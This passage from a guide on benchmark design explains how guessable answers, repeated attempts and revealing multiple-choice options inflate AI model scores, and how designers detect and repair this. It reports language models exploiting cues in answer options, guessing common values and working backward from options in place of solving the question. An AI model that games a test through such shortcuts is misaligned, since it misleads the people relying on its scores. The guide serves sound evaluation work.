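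Counting questions have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how many "happy" numbers there were in short intervals. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) No interval contained more than four happy numbers. The June version nearly always answered 0 or 1, usually without showing its working, and scored 35.2%, compared with 83.6% for the March version.

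That 35.2% may reflect no skill. About one in seven numbers below 10,000 is happy. If happy numbers were scattered at random, always answering 1 would be right for nearly four in ten intervals of the length that Chen and colleagues used. A designer can check for this problem by scoring a few constant answers, such as 0, 1 and 2, on all the numerical items in a benchmark.

### The filters behind Beam

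The most complete published list of guessable question types is in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company built its first open-weight model. Reflection used the list to discard some of the more than a million math and science questions it started with for reinforcement learning. According to the report, guessable questions reward bad reasoning and also keep a model from benefiting from longer reasoning, because the model learns to guess partway through.

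The examples in this table are illustrations, apart from the matrix rank and the common values 0, 1 and π, which are Reflection's.

| What Reflection dropped | Example | Why the answer is easy to get |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no and multiple-choice questions | "Is this group abelian?" | There are two candidates, or a printed handful |
| Wording that lists the candidates | "Does the sequence converge, diverge or oscillate?" | The question is multiple choice without the letters |
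| Quantities with few possible values | The rank of a matrix, or the chance of an event with few outcomes | The solver can list every value |
| Answers that are common across the whole pool | An integral equal to 0, 1 or π | Betting on a favorite pays off over many questions |
| Questions that a memorized definition or formula answers | The area of an ellipse | Recall replaces derivation |
| Questions that reveal or trivialize the answer | "Show that x = 3 is a solution. What is x?" | The solver can copy it |

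Most of these filters also suit benchmarks, but removing questions that can be answered by recalling a formula is not always appropriate. Someone who recites a formula knows it, and benchmarks of factual knowledge such as SimpleQA test recall. Reflection's own pipeline does not cleanly separate recall from derivation. The report's example of a derivation turned into a short-answer question is finding the moment of inertia of a uniform disk, which many physics students can recite.

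The filter for common answers also needs to be less strict in a benchmark. Reflection had enough questions to discard thousands, but a designer with a hundred questions from experts has few to spare. Sometimes a question is also hard precisely because it requires proving that a quantity is zero. Keeping such answers to a small share of the set is enough to ensure that a model gains little by always guessing the same one.

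A text search alone won't find every question with few plausible answers. *Big-Math* searched for "true", "false", "yes" and "no" in the answer or the solution. This kind of search misses questions whose answer is "converges" or "odd", which have just as few possible answers. For multiple-choice questions, *Big-Math* added a language model as a second filter, and its developers inspected 100 questions that the model had flagged and 100 that it had not. The same inspection would suit a filter for questions with few plausible answers.

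### How unlikely a correct guess should be

The research organization Epoch AI requires the problems in its mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who has not done the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. The answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, and reviewers check each problem for shortcuts.

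Guessing helps weak models most, so even a 1% limit on the chance of a correct guess can be too loose for a very hard benchmark. When FrontierMath came out, none of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems. If every problem had a 1% chance of being guessed correctly, guessing could have accounted for about half of the best score.

The limit also seems to apply to a single guess. The contributors' guidelines in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (June 2026, revised October 2026) give no percentage, but their "unguessable" rule covers a reader who guesses several times.

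The organizers admit that unguessability was "sometimes hard to achieve". Several questions turned out to have very few possible answers, which were fairly easy to guess. The organizers do not list these questions, but the published set includes some possible examples. One asks for the rank of a group attached to an elliptic curve, and another for the number of pieces that remain when certain planes are removed from a surface-like object in four-dimensional space. A third asks for a dimension and tells the solver to answer ∞ if it is not finite, which adds one option to what is probably a short list of plausible answers.

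The difficulty comes partly from mathematics itself. Ranks, dimensions and numbers of components are among the quantities mathematicians care about most, and they are often small. An expert writing questions about their own research will naturally ask for them.

### What repeated attempts do to a small chance

Developers often let a model try each question several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure known as pass@k for k attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of hitting the key by luck, the chance of at least one hit is

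1 − (1 − p)^k

For a 5% guess and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

| Chance of a lucky hit per attempt | After 3 attempts | After 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 20% (blind choice among five values) | 49% | 99% |
| 50% (yes/no) | 88% | Almost 100% |

To keep the chance of at least one correct guess in 20 attempts below 1%, a designer needs a chance of about 0.05% per attempt, or one in 2,000. This calculation assumes that guesses vary between attempts, since a model that always guesses 1 gains nothing from trying again.

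*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model with no extra math training solved every problem in a set of probability problems at least once in 8,192 attempts. The answers took only 30 different values, so random guessing among them would have found about 97% of the answers within 100 attempts.

Some developers limit their use of the measure for this reason. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its comparison of repeated attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts because more would give flawed reasoning extra chances to reach the right answer by luck. But if each guess has a 5% chance of being right, 32 attempts will still include at least one correct guess 81% of the time.

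Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if a set share of the attempts are right. Across five types of math problem, the model without extra training solved 15% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four fifths. The best of the trained models solved 34% and 23% at the same thresholds. Such a threshold removes occasional lucky guesses, but it also discards difficult solutions that a model finds only occasionally. It also doesn't protect against a model that gives the same answer every time, because a model that always answers 1 gets every attempt right on problems whose correct answer is 1.

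### Were Leipzig's rare successes guesses?

After the Leipzig workshop, the data company Surge AI ran three models 20 times on each of the 100 questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* gives the number of questions each model solved at least once and how often it solved them.

| Model | Correct share of all runs | Questions solved at least once | Questions solved in at least 5 of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
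| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 75 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 40 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 44 | 24 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro when one success is enough to count a question as solved, but lower on the other two measures. Of the 44 questions Claude solved, it solved 19 in no more than three runs.

Claude may have solved these 19 questions by luck, but the totals are not enough to tell. It solved each of them in at most three runs and never solved another 56. If it had been guessing on all 75 with a 5% chance of being right in each run, it should have solved about 48 at least once. A chance of about 1.5% on every question would produce the observed 19, but so would higher chances on a handful of questions with few plausible answers and no chance on the others.

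Real solutions could also explain these results. A model can fail at a long derivation in most runs and still occasionally get it right, and the organizers note that every model's results varied greatly between runs. They also found that weaker models, given 20 attempts, had already solved two of the four questions that all the newer models failed in a single attempt in September 2026. They take this to mean that one attempt by a stronger model does not replace many attempts by weaker ones, but lucky guesses on those two questions would produce the same result.

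A model's wrong answers can help show whether its correct ones were guesses. If 20 runs on a question give 2, 3, 4 and 6 about equally often, and the correct answer is 6, the model was probably choosing among small numbers. But if the correct answer is a 12-digit number, even two correct runs are very unlikely to be luck. The surest evidence is the model's working, which someone has to read.

### Repairs and their limits

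A writer can often replace a yes/no question with a request for the fact that proves the answer. For example, the writer can ask for the smallest prime factor of 17,947, which is 131, instead of asking whether 17,947 is prime. A composite number this size has 32 possible smallest prime factors, so a blind guess among them is right about 3% of the time.

How easily a model can guess a factor depends on the number. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About 56% of the composites in that range are even, so a model could get that score by always answering 2, which makes the question easier to guess than the yes/no version. The designer has to pick numbers with no small factors, and those numbers must be larger to bring the chance of a correct guess below Epoch AI's 1%. A product of two five-digit primes leaves more than 8,000 possible answers, but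 factoring it by hand is impractical, so the question suits only models that can run code.

The new item also tests something slightly different, because one can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. The repair doesn't work for prime numbers, which have no smaller factor other than 1 to ask for, just as true general statements have no counterexample.

Another fix is to ask for a large quantity that depends on the whole solution. One Leipzig question asks for the rank of a 6 by 6 by 6 array of numbers, here meaning the smallest number of simple pieces that add up to the array. The rank alone would be easy to guess, so the question also asks for a "checksum", the sum of the squares of one coordinate from every piece, which a solver can compute only after finding the pieces.

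According to *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics, changing the parameters of a known calculation often gives a problem whose answer nobody could guess from the original answer. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* usually asks for at least one quantity that depends on the particular problem, which rules out answers that consist only of universal constants. When a formula is too complicated to compare directly, the model returns a short program, and the grader runs it on test cases.

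A question whose answer is a large number is still guessable if the solver can reach that number without the difficult step. Another Leipzig question asks for coordinates that realize a surface made of 34 triangles as a solid shape with flat faces. The final answer is only the number of distinct values among 11 sums of coordinates, multiplied by the number of holes in the surface. Counting corners, edges and triangles shows that the surface has four holes. A solver can assume that all 11 sums differ and answer 44 without finding any coordinates. The organizers have not published the answer key, and other valid coordinates might give a different count, but the final answer depends very little on the hardest part of the task.

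Large answers can also shift the difficulty from ideas to arithmetic. Under the Leipzig guidelines, a question should not be hard solely because of a computation, and Reflection wanted its generated math problems to be hard because of deep reasoning rather than large numbers. Access to tools then strongly affects scores. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the Leipzig questions without running code and 90 with it, although the second run also used a higher effort setting. For decimal answers, Reflection found that using 9.8 or 9.81 for gravitational acceleration could decide whether correct reasoning earned a reward, so it rewrote such questions to state the constants, units and precision.

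If a subject calls for yes/no questions, a designer can combine several into one item and require every answer to be right. With seven independent questions, a blind guess has a 1 in 2^7 (0.8%) chance of being right. This meets Epoch AI's limit for a single guess, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 15%. Ten questions would reduce that to about 2%.

The calculation holds only if the seven correct answers are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". If each has a 70% chance of being "no", answering "no" to all of them succeeds 8% of the time. Seven statements about the same object are often related, so that one answer settles two or three others. Partial knowledge also helps, because a model that knows four of the answers has a one in eight chance of guessing the other three.

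Combined items also penalize good models heavily. A model that answers 90% of the individual questions correctly gets all seven right only 48% of the time, if its errors are independent. Partial credit would reduce this penalty, but a model would again have a 50% chance of guessing each part correctly. Combined items can also be hard to grade. Reflection dropped questions that asked for several separate answers because its automatic checks could not mark them as a single right or wrong result. For seven yes/no answers, the question can ask for one string in a fixed order, such as YNNYYNY, which a simple program can mark.

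## Testing whether the options give the answer away

In the options-only test, a tester shows a model the options of a multiple-choice item without the question and asks which one is most likely to be correct. If the model reliably beats chance across many items, something about the options may be revealing the correct answer.

Earlier researchers had trained special models on incomplete questions, but Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, were the first to run this test by prompting large language models. They tested four open models on three benchmarks: ARC, a set of school science questions; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer letter. The highest score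 was 58.5%, by Meta's Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%. HellaSwag was the only one of the three with keys written by people and distractors written by a model, so a difference in style may have given the keys away.

### How to run the test

1. Remove the question and ask the model for the most likely option. Tell it to guess if necessary, and record how often it still refuses.
2. Ask about each item several times, shuffling the options each time.
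3. For at least a sample of the items, place the key in every position in turn and average the results.
4. Compare the score with chance, and with what the model would earn from its preference for certain positions alone.
5. Repeat with several models, including the strongest available.

The instruction to guess can affect the result. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) told models to use "any strategy necessary". When they switched to a standard prompt, the ARC score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 48% to 41%. They attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer.

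Repeated shuffling helps a designer find the individual items whose options give away the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed a model the options of each question from a Ukrainian judges' exam eight times, in random orders. Random guessing among four options gets five or more of eight right only 2.7% of the time, so Ovcharov flagged items that the model got right at least five times. This threshold would still wrongly flag about 27 of 1,000 items whose options give nothing away.

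A tester also needs many items to interpret the score for a whole set. With 400 four-option items, a blind guesser can easily score 4 points above or below 25%. To distinguish a 2-point excess from luck, the tester needs about 1,800 items.

### Why a model that always answers A can seem to have found a cue

Many models favor certain answer positions, which can lift a score above chance when the correct answers are unevenly spread. Ovcharov tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on judges' exam items, and it answered A on 92% of them. The correct answer was A on 29% of the items, so always answering A would have scored about the same as the model's 29.2%. The model's score is therefore not strong evidence that the options give the answer away, even though it is more than eight standard errors above the 25% expected by chance, based on almost 7,900 answers.

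To correct for this, Ovcharov calculates what the habit earns by itself, which extends the earlier yes/no calculation to four positions. If a₁ to a₄ are the shares of the model's answers in each position, and q₁ to q₄ are the shares of the keys, then

habit = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + a₃q₃ + a₄q₄

For Llama 3.1 8B, this comes to 28.7%, which leaves an excess of only half a point.

Placing the key in each position in turn cancels the effect of a model's position bias on its average accuracy, without requiring an estimate of the bias. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the key in the first position is a₁, the rate at which it picks that position, and the same holds for the other three positions. The four rates add up to 1, so the four accuracies average 25%, however strong the bias is. An average reliably above 25% must come from the content of the options.

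Ovcharov ran this check on three models with 400 items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was strongly biased toward the last position, so its accuracy ranged from 12% when the correct answer was at A to 65% when it was at D. It averaged 36%, so it was also using information in the options. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had almost no position bias and averaged 50%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27%, which is too close to chance to count as a leak.

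### What a trained classifier finds

A question set can contain cues even if a model scores at chance when shown only the options. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) points out that a pattern may appear only when the whole input is visible. For instance, the right option might repeat an unusual word from the question, which an options-only test cannot detect. A prompted model can also miss a pattern in the options themselves because it has not learned that the pattern marks the right one.

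Chandak and colleagues dealt with the second problem in July 2025 by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict the correct answer from the options alone. If a benchmark had its own training questions, they trained the model on those. Otherwise they split the test questions in half at random, trained on one half and measured accuracy on the other.

The last column of the table applies the correction for guessing.

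| Question set | Options | Chance | Trained classifier | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25% | 93% | 91% |

The benefit of training a classifier is clearest on GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag. Its makers selected this subset partly because prompted models did worse on it without the question, but the classifier did better on it than on HellaSwag. The selection had removed cues that prompted models already recognized and left others that a model could learn.

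Prompting and training even give opposite results on whether MMLU-Pro improved on MMLU. MMLU-Pro's makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* used prompting and found that, after correcting for guessing, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's. Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier gained considerably more from MMLU-Pro's. In their tests, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro with prompting alone and 41% after training. The extra distractors may share a style that models do not normally associate with wrong answers but can learn to spot.

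Some cues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria, and the answer marked correct is much longer than the other nine options. Another asks for a total change in entropy, and the answer marked correct is 0 with no unit, while the other nine options are in joules per kelvin. Google's Gemma 3 27B got the entropy question wrong with and without the options, so an obvious cue does not help every model.

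The trained classifier's score is a lower limit on how well the options separate right answers from wrong ones, since a better classifier might find more patterns. The score does not show that leaderboard models use these patterns. Qwen3-4B also has general knowledge, so part of its score may come from rejecting plainly false options. But some sets seem to require little knowledge, since DeBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, did about as well on MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA v2. It learned nothing useful, however, from the sets with ten options.

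A designer who wants a result for every item can use cross-validation, as *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends for benchmarks that combine text and images. The designer divides the items into, say, five groups, trains a classifier on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been tested. Every item then has a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. Near-copies of an item should go in the same group, because otherwise a classifier can train on one copy and get the other right by memorization.

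### Whether models use the options when they can see the question

An options-only score shows how well a model could do without the question. In an ordinary test, a model that can answer the question may not need cues from the options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* addresses this by comparing questions with and without options. The study filtered out questions that make no sense without options, such as those beginning "Which of the following".

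The study's measure of exploitation builds on the guessing formula. Let F be a model's score on the open version and M its score when it sees m options before it starts reasoning. Exploitation is the part of M that blind guessing would not explain:

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/m]

A model that gets 50% on the open version should get 62.5% with four options. If it gets 85%, then E is 22.5 points.

Nearly every model did better with the options than blind guessing would explain. For models above about 50 billion parameters, the raw gap between M and F was 30 to 40 points. Some of this gap may be harmless, because a model can work out an answer, make a small slip and pick the nearest option. This happened in only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

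The study also distinguished between the help models got from the options alone and the help they got from combining the options with the question. Some models reasoned about the question before seeing the options, then had to choose immediately. All but one scored lower this way than when they saw the options from the start, even after a correction for their options-only scores. An options-only test cannot detect a model working backward from an option to the question, so a low score on it does not mean that the options are harmless.

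Removing the right answer from some items made the options less useful for guessing. The study replaced one option in each item with a statement that no other option was correct. This statement replaced the right answer in about a quarter of items and a wrong one in the rest. In the options-only test, the change cut the reasoning models' lead over other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Part of the drop came from reasoning models choosing the new option too often. They chose it 56% of the time, although it was right only about a quarter of the time.

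In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) used 820 commonsense questions to test whether models relied too heavily on cues in the options. None of the 12 models did so when it could also see the question, and they argue that such cues do not explain high leaderboard rankings.

The two results are compatible, because a model can ignore superficial cues and still use the options to check its work. Balepur and Rudinger tested for reliance on superficial cues, while the exploitation measure also includes checking against the options. Their models also date from before reasoning models became common. If a designer wants a benchmark to measure how well a model answers without options, checking against them inflates the score, even though it takes skill.

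### When the model works out the missing question

A model can also pass the options-only test by reconstructing the question. *BenchMarker* gives an example whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only option related to drinks. It might instead infer that the question is about recycling, since the other three are hard to recycle, and answer the inferred question.

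According to Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, the second strategy uses the knowledge the item was meant to test, so a model can answer correctly from the options alone without the item being flawed. They ran 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without step-by-step reasoning. All the models scored well above chance on the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved options-only scores in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when the models could also see the question.

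They then read 180 reasoning traces from three of the models on ARC. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what several options had in common or guessed the question. When a trace included a guessed question, the guess matched the original question's meaning 83% of the time if the model chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

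These percentages cover only traces in which the model guessed a question, so they do not mean that 83% of all options-only successes came from guessing one. One researcher sorted the traces, and a second checked 20 of them. The traces may also leave out what drove the choice. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked that the traces fitted the chosen answers and that they mentioned odd changes the researchers had made to the options, such as adding a duplicate. But a model could pass the first check by picking an option because of a cue and then making up a question to fit it.

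The earlier study by Balepur and colleagues also suggests that guessing the question is only part of the explanation. They had Llama 2 infer a question from the answer options on ARC and then answer it. In 43 cases, the model wrote an answerable question and chose the correct option. Its question matched the original in 42% of these cases and differed in the rest.

*BenchMarker* counts an item as having a shortcut only if three strong models, by majority vote, find the correct answer from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the original. When GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, it agreed with human labels on 82% of a sample of 271 items, compared with 64% for labeling every item as free of shortcuts.

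The rule depends on models reconstructing questions through skill, but they can also do so from memory. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had models reconstruct medical exam questions from the options and treated success as a rough sign that the model had seen the question before. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. They were just as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, which suggests that most of their scores did not come from memorized questions.

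Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, attribute more to memorization. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions from 15 subjects of CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark similar to MMLU. Its options-only score on those subjects rose from 33% to 63%, while its score on 15 other subjects rose only from 32% to 34%. This shows that memorizing questions can produce a high options-only score, but not that it produced the scores of models already in use.

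Cao and colleagues also replaced the distractors in MMLU with wrong options from other items in the same subject, and Qwen2-72B's score fell from 49% to 35%. They think this suggests the model had memorized particular sets of options. But new distractors would also prevent a model from inferring the question from the options or spotting the odd one out, so the result fits all three explanations.

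A designer can sometimes find out whether a suspected cue gives away an item's answer by changing the cue. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, and the model switched to the glass bottle.

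### Filtering the Ukrainian judges' exam

In August 2026, Ovcharov tried to stop answers being given away in the judges' exam by deleting the items that a model could answer without the question, but found that this did not work against stronger models.

Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges publishes its test questions for appellate court candidates, along with the official answers. Ovcharov extracted 11,990 of these questions, each with four options. One is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The official answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong options is "perform various everyday transactions". Even without seeing the question, someone who knows the civil code would recognize the first as its wording and the second as a misquotation.

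Simple tricks achieved little on this exam. Always answering A scored 29%, and choosing the option with the most words scored 30%. Searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the options' wording scored 13%, because the search rarely singled out one option. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 38% across eight shuffles of each item.

Haiku's correct answers were concentrated in certain items. It chose the key all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would be expected to do this on fewer than one item in the whole exam. It never chose the key on another 3,517. Ovcharov removed every item that Haiku got right at least five times, along with nine that produced too few readable answers. This left 8,128 items, or 68% of the exam.

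Without seeing the question, Haiku scored 20% on the remaining items, and GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. After the correction for guessing, GPT-5.6's score corresponds to recognizing 35% of the correct answers.

| Model | Options-only score on the 8,128 kept items | Expected from position habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 points |
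| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | 3.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for filtering) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 points |

Ovcharov tested 18 models besides Haiku. Apart from the top four in the table, none scored more than 3.1 points above what it would get just from its tendency to pick certain answer positions.

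### Why the filter did not carry over

The filter could remove only the leaks that Haiku could detect. Many distractors in the exam misstate the law regardless of the question, and a model that is better at law can reject more of them. When shown the questions for a sample of the kept items, GPT-5.6 answered 96% correctly and Haiku answered 58%. An item on which Haiku has to guess may therefore contain three options that GPT-5.6 can identify as false without seeing the question.

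Haiku's own score of 20% was a misleading measure of how clean the set was. Ovcharov had deleted the items on which Haiku preferred the key, so its score was bound to fall whether or not the remaining options gave the answer away. To check whether a filter has worked, a designer needs a model that wasn't used in the filtering, preferably a stronger one.

The filter did find items whose options give the answer away. On a sample of 200 deleted items, 11 of the 12 other models Ovcharov tested scored between 52% and 79% without seeing the question. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which tends to choose A. So almost any capable model can guess many of the deleted items from the options alone, while many of the kept items can be guessed only by the strongest models.

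GPT-5.6 might instead have memorized the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov looked for signs of memorization in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but not in GPT-5.6 itself, by hiding one distractor and asking the model to reproduce it, which legal knowledge alone would not make possible. Gemini reproduced the distractor almost word for word in 9% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6%, so some of the exam may have been in their training data. But in the options-only test, they did no better on these questions than on the others.

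Longer reasoning is also an unlikely explanation. When Ovcharov had Sonnet 4.6 reason step by step, its options-only score on 400 items rose from 34% to 39%, which could be chance. With the question visible, the same instruction raised its score from 74% to 81%. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger also found that reasoning had a modest effect. The reasoning models in the test-exploiter study may have done well from the options alone partly because they were generally more capable.

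The experiment covers one exam and one filtering model, and no lawyers took the options-only test. Ovcharov did not check whether GPT-5.6 was inferring the missing questions, so some of its correct answers may reflect the legal knowledge that the exam is meant to test. But the exam is also meant to test whether a candidate can apply the right rule to the question, and recognizing a true statement of law does not require that.

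Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different developers and accepting that fewer items will survive. This should catch more leaks, but the test needs repeating when stronger models appear because they may reveal others. Filtering also affects rankings, because it removes items on which the filtering model does well and can penalize other models that tend to make the same choices. Designers should therefore be careful about filtering with a model they plan to compare with others.

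Using new distractors did not produce a neutral set either. In a sample of 197 items, Ovcharov replaced the distractors with correct answers from other items, so that every option was a true statement of law. Sonnet 4.6's options-only score fell from 39% to 17%, well below chance. Ovcharov considers such a set just as exploitable, because a test-taker could do the opposite of what the model does. That seems too pessimistic, since someone who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would be right only 28% of the time. Still, a score so far below chance shows that the options contain a pattern, which a trained classifier might exploit better.

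### Options that point back to the question

Ovcharov ran the same options-only test on 1,655 four-option items from LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss university law exams. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 23%, slightly below chance. When they could also see the question, they scored 81% and 64%.

The difference comes from how the options are written. A LEXam question lists several numbered statements, and the options are combinations such as "i and iii". Removing the question also removes the statements, so a model can't use legal knowledge to choose an option. An option in the Ukrainian exam is usually a complete legal statement, which a model can evaluate without the question.

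This format hides the content of the options, but the combinations can still form a pattern. If the options are "i and ii", "i and iii", "i and iv" and "ii and iii", a test-taker may suspect that statement i is true because it appears in three of them. The two models found no such pattern in LEXam, though a trained classifier would be a stricter check. The format also protects only against guessing without the question. Once a model can see the statements, it can judge some of them and eliminate combinations. Ruling out statement ii, for example, leaves only two of these four options.

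## Turning multiple-choice items into open questions

Deleting the options removes every cue they contain, including cues that no current model can detect. But the options may also have shown the solver what kind of answer to give, and without them the answers are free text. The designer therefore has to make the question clear without its options and find a reliable way to grade the answers.

### One item, step by step

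The MMLU-Pro entropy question mentioned above asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen at 298 K doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The keyed answer is 0, because the gas gains 2.88 joules per kelvin (J/K) and its surroundings lose the same amount. Chandak and colleagues show Gemma 3 27B's responses to the question with and without answer options. In both, the model calculated the change for the gas alone. It answered 2.89 J/K without options and picked the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, when it had them.

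1. Remove the options and read what is left. Here it is still a complete question.
2. Check that it has one answer. Someone who has not seen the key lists every answer they could defend. Here there are two, because "total" could cover the gas and its surroundings or only the whole of the gas.
3. Add the missing precision. "The gas and its surroundings together" would settle the meaning, but 0 would still be an easy bet. It is safer to ask for two numbers, the change for the gas and the change for the surroundings, in J/K and separated by a comma. The key becomes 2.88, −2.88.
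4. List the equivalent answers. A name needs its synonyms and abbreviations, and a number needs an accepted range. A range of 1% either way would let in 2.89, which Gemma reached through a small slip in arithmetic.
5. Choose a grader. For this item, a short program that reads two numbers and checks them against the ranges is enough.
6. Test the grader against people. Someone marks a sample of real answers by hand, and the designer looks into every disagreement. The program might, for instance, misread a minus sign typed as a long dash.

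The new version is harder to guess, but a solver who has the first number could still get the second by luck, since −2.88 and 0 are the only likely candidates.

A language model can do much of the rewriting. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes instructions to put the units of a numerical item in the question, so that the answer key is just a number. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial knowledge, used a rewriting prompt that prohibited hints about the range of the answer. If the original item had several correct statements, the new question states how many points the answer should include. That number is a small hint, but without it a solver cannot tell when an answer is complete.

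### Questions that need their options

Some multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. One example from Liu and colleagues asks which of the following is true about the geometry of the glycinium cation, a charged form of the amino acid glycine. The correct option is that both carbon atoms and both oxygen atoms lie in the same plane, but without the options, many other true statements would also answer the question.

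One remedy is to ask directly for the fact in the answer key, in this case how the two carbon and two oxygen atoms are arranged, and to accept "same plane" or "planar". The rewritten question now has one answer, but it also reveals which atoms to look at, and "planar" is among the few arrangements anyone would suggest.

The other remedy is to turn each option into a statement and ask for a list of true or false verdicts. Like the combined yes/no items described earlier, such a list is hard to guess only if the verdicts are independent. An ordinary multiple-choice item has exactly one true option, so a guesser who knows this will get a five-statement list right one time in five. Models don't seem to rely on this yet. In 72% of the lists GPT-5 got wrong, it had marked more than one statement true. A model trained on these lists could learn the pattern, so a writer should vary the number of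 true statements.

Such a list is also not an open question, since the solver still sees every option. These lists make up half of Liu and colleagues' converted version of EMMA, a benchmark that combines text and images, and a fifth of their converted MMLU-Pro.

Other "which of the following" questions are easy to convert. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan et al., 2026) quotes an MMLU-Pro item that asks which of the following is the body cavity containing the pituitary gland. "Which body cavity contains the pituitary gland?" works just as well, once the designer has decided whether to accept the dorsal cavity, which includes the cranial cavity. Removing every item that contains "which of the following" would discard this one along with those that can't be converted.

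### How many items survive

Most researchers filter questions instead of rewriting them, and they lose many questions this way. *Shared Doubt* (2026), a study of how confident models are in different languages, kept only questions that GPT-4.1 rated at least 8 out of 10 for how answerable they were without the answer options.

| Source | Question set | Filter | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* | MMLU-Pro | Text search | 7,130 of 12,032 (59%) |
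| Liu and colleagues | Sample of MMLU-Pro | Language model | 489 of 1,000 (49%) |
| *Shared Doubt* | Global-MMLU | Text search, then a language model | 4,215 of 14,042 (30%) |
| Chandak and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | Language model | About 5,500 of 12,000 (46%) |
| Chandak and colleagues | 800 of those 5,500 | Two people | 493 of 800 (62%) |
| Chandak and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | Two people | 126 of 198 (64%) |

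The two people in the fifth row rejected more than a third of the questions that a language model had approved. If the 800 questions were typical, about 28% of MMLU-Pro would pass both filters.

Filtering also changes the benchmark's mix of subjects. Questions with numerical answers are kept more often, so the filtered MMLU-Pro leans toward science and mathematics, with far fewer questions on law, psychology and history. This mix raises the score of a model that is good at mathematics, even if the change of format doesn't. A designer has to use the same items in both formats to compare them fairly, and will probably have to write new questions in the subjects that lost most to keep the original balance.

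### Choosing a grader

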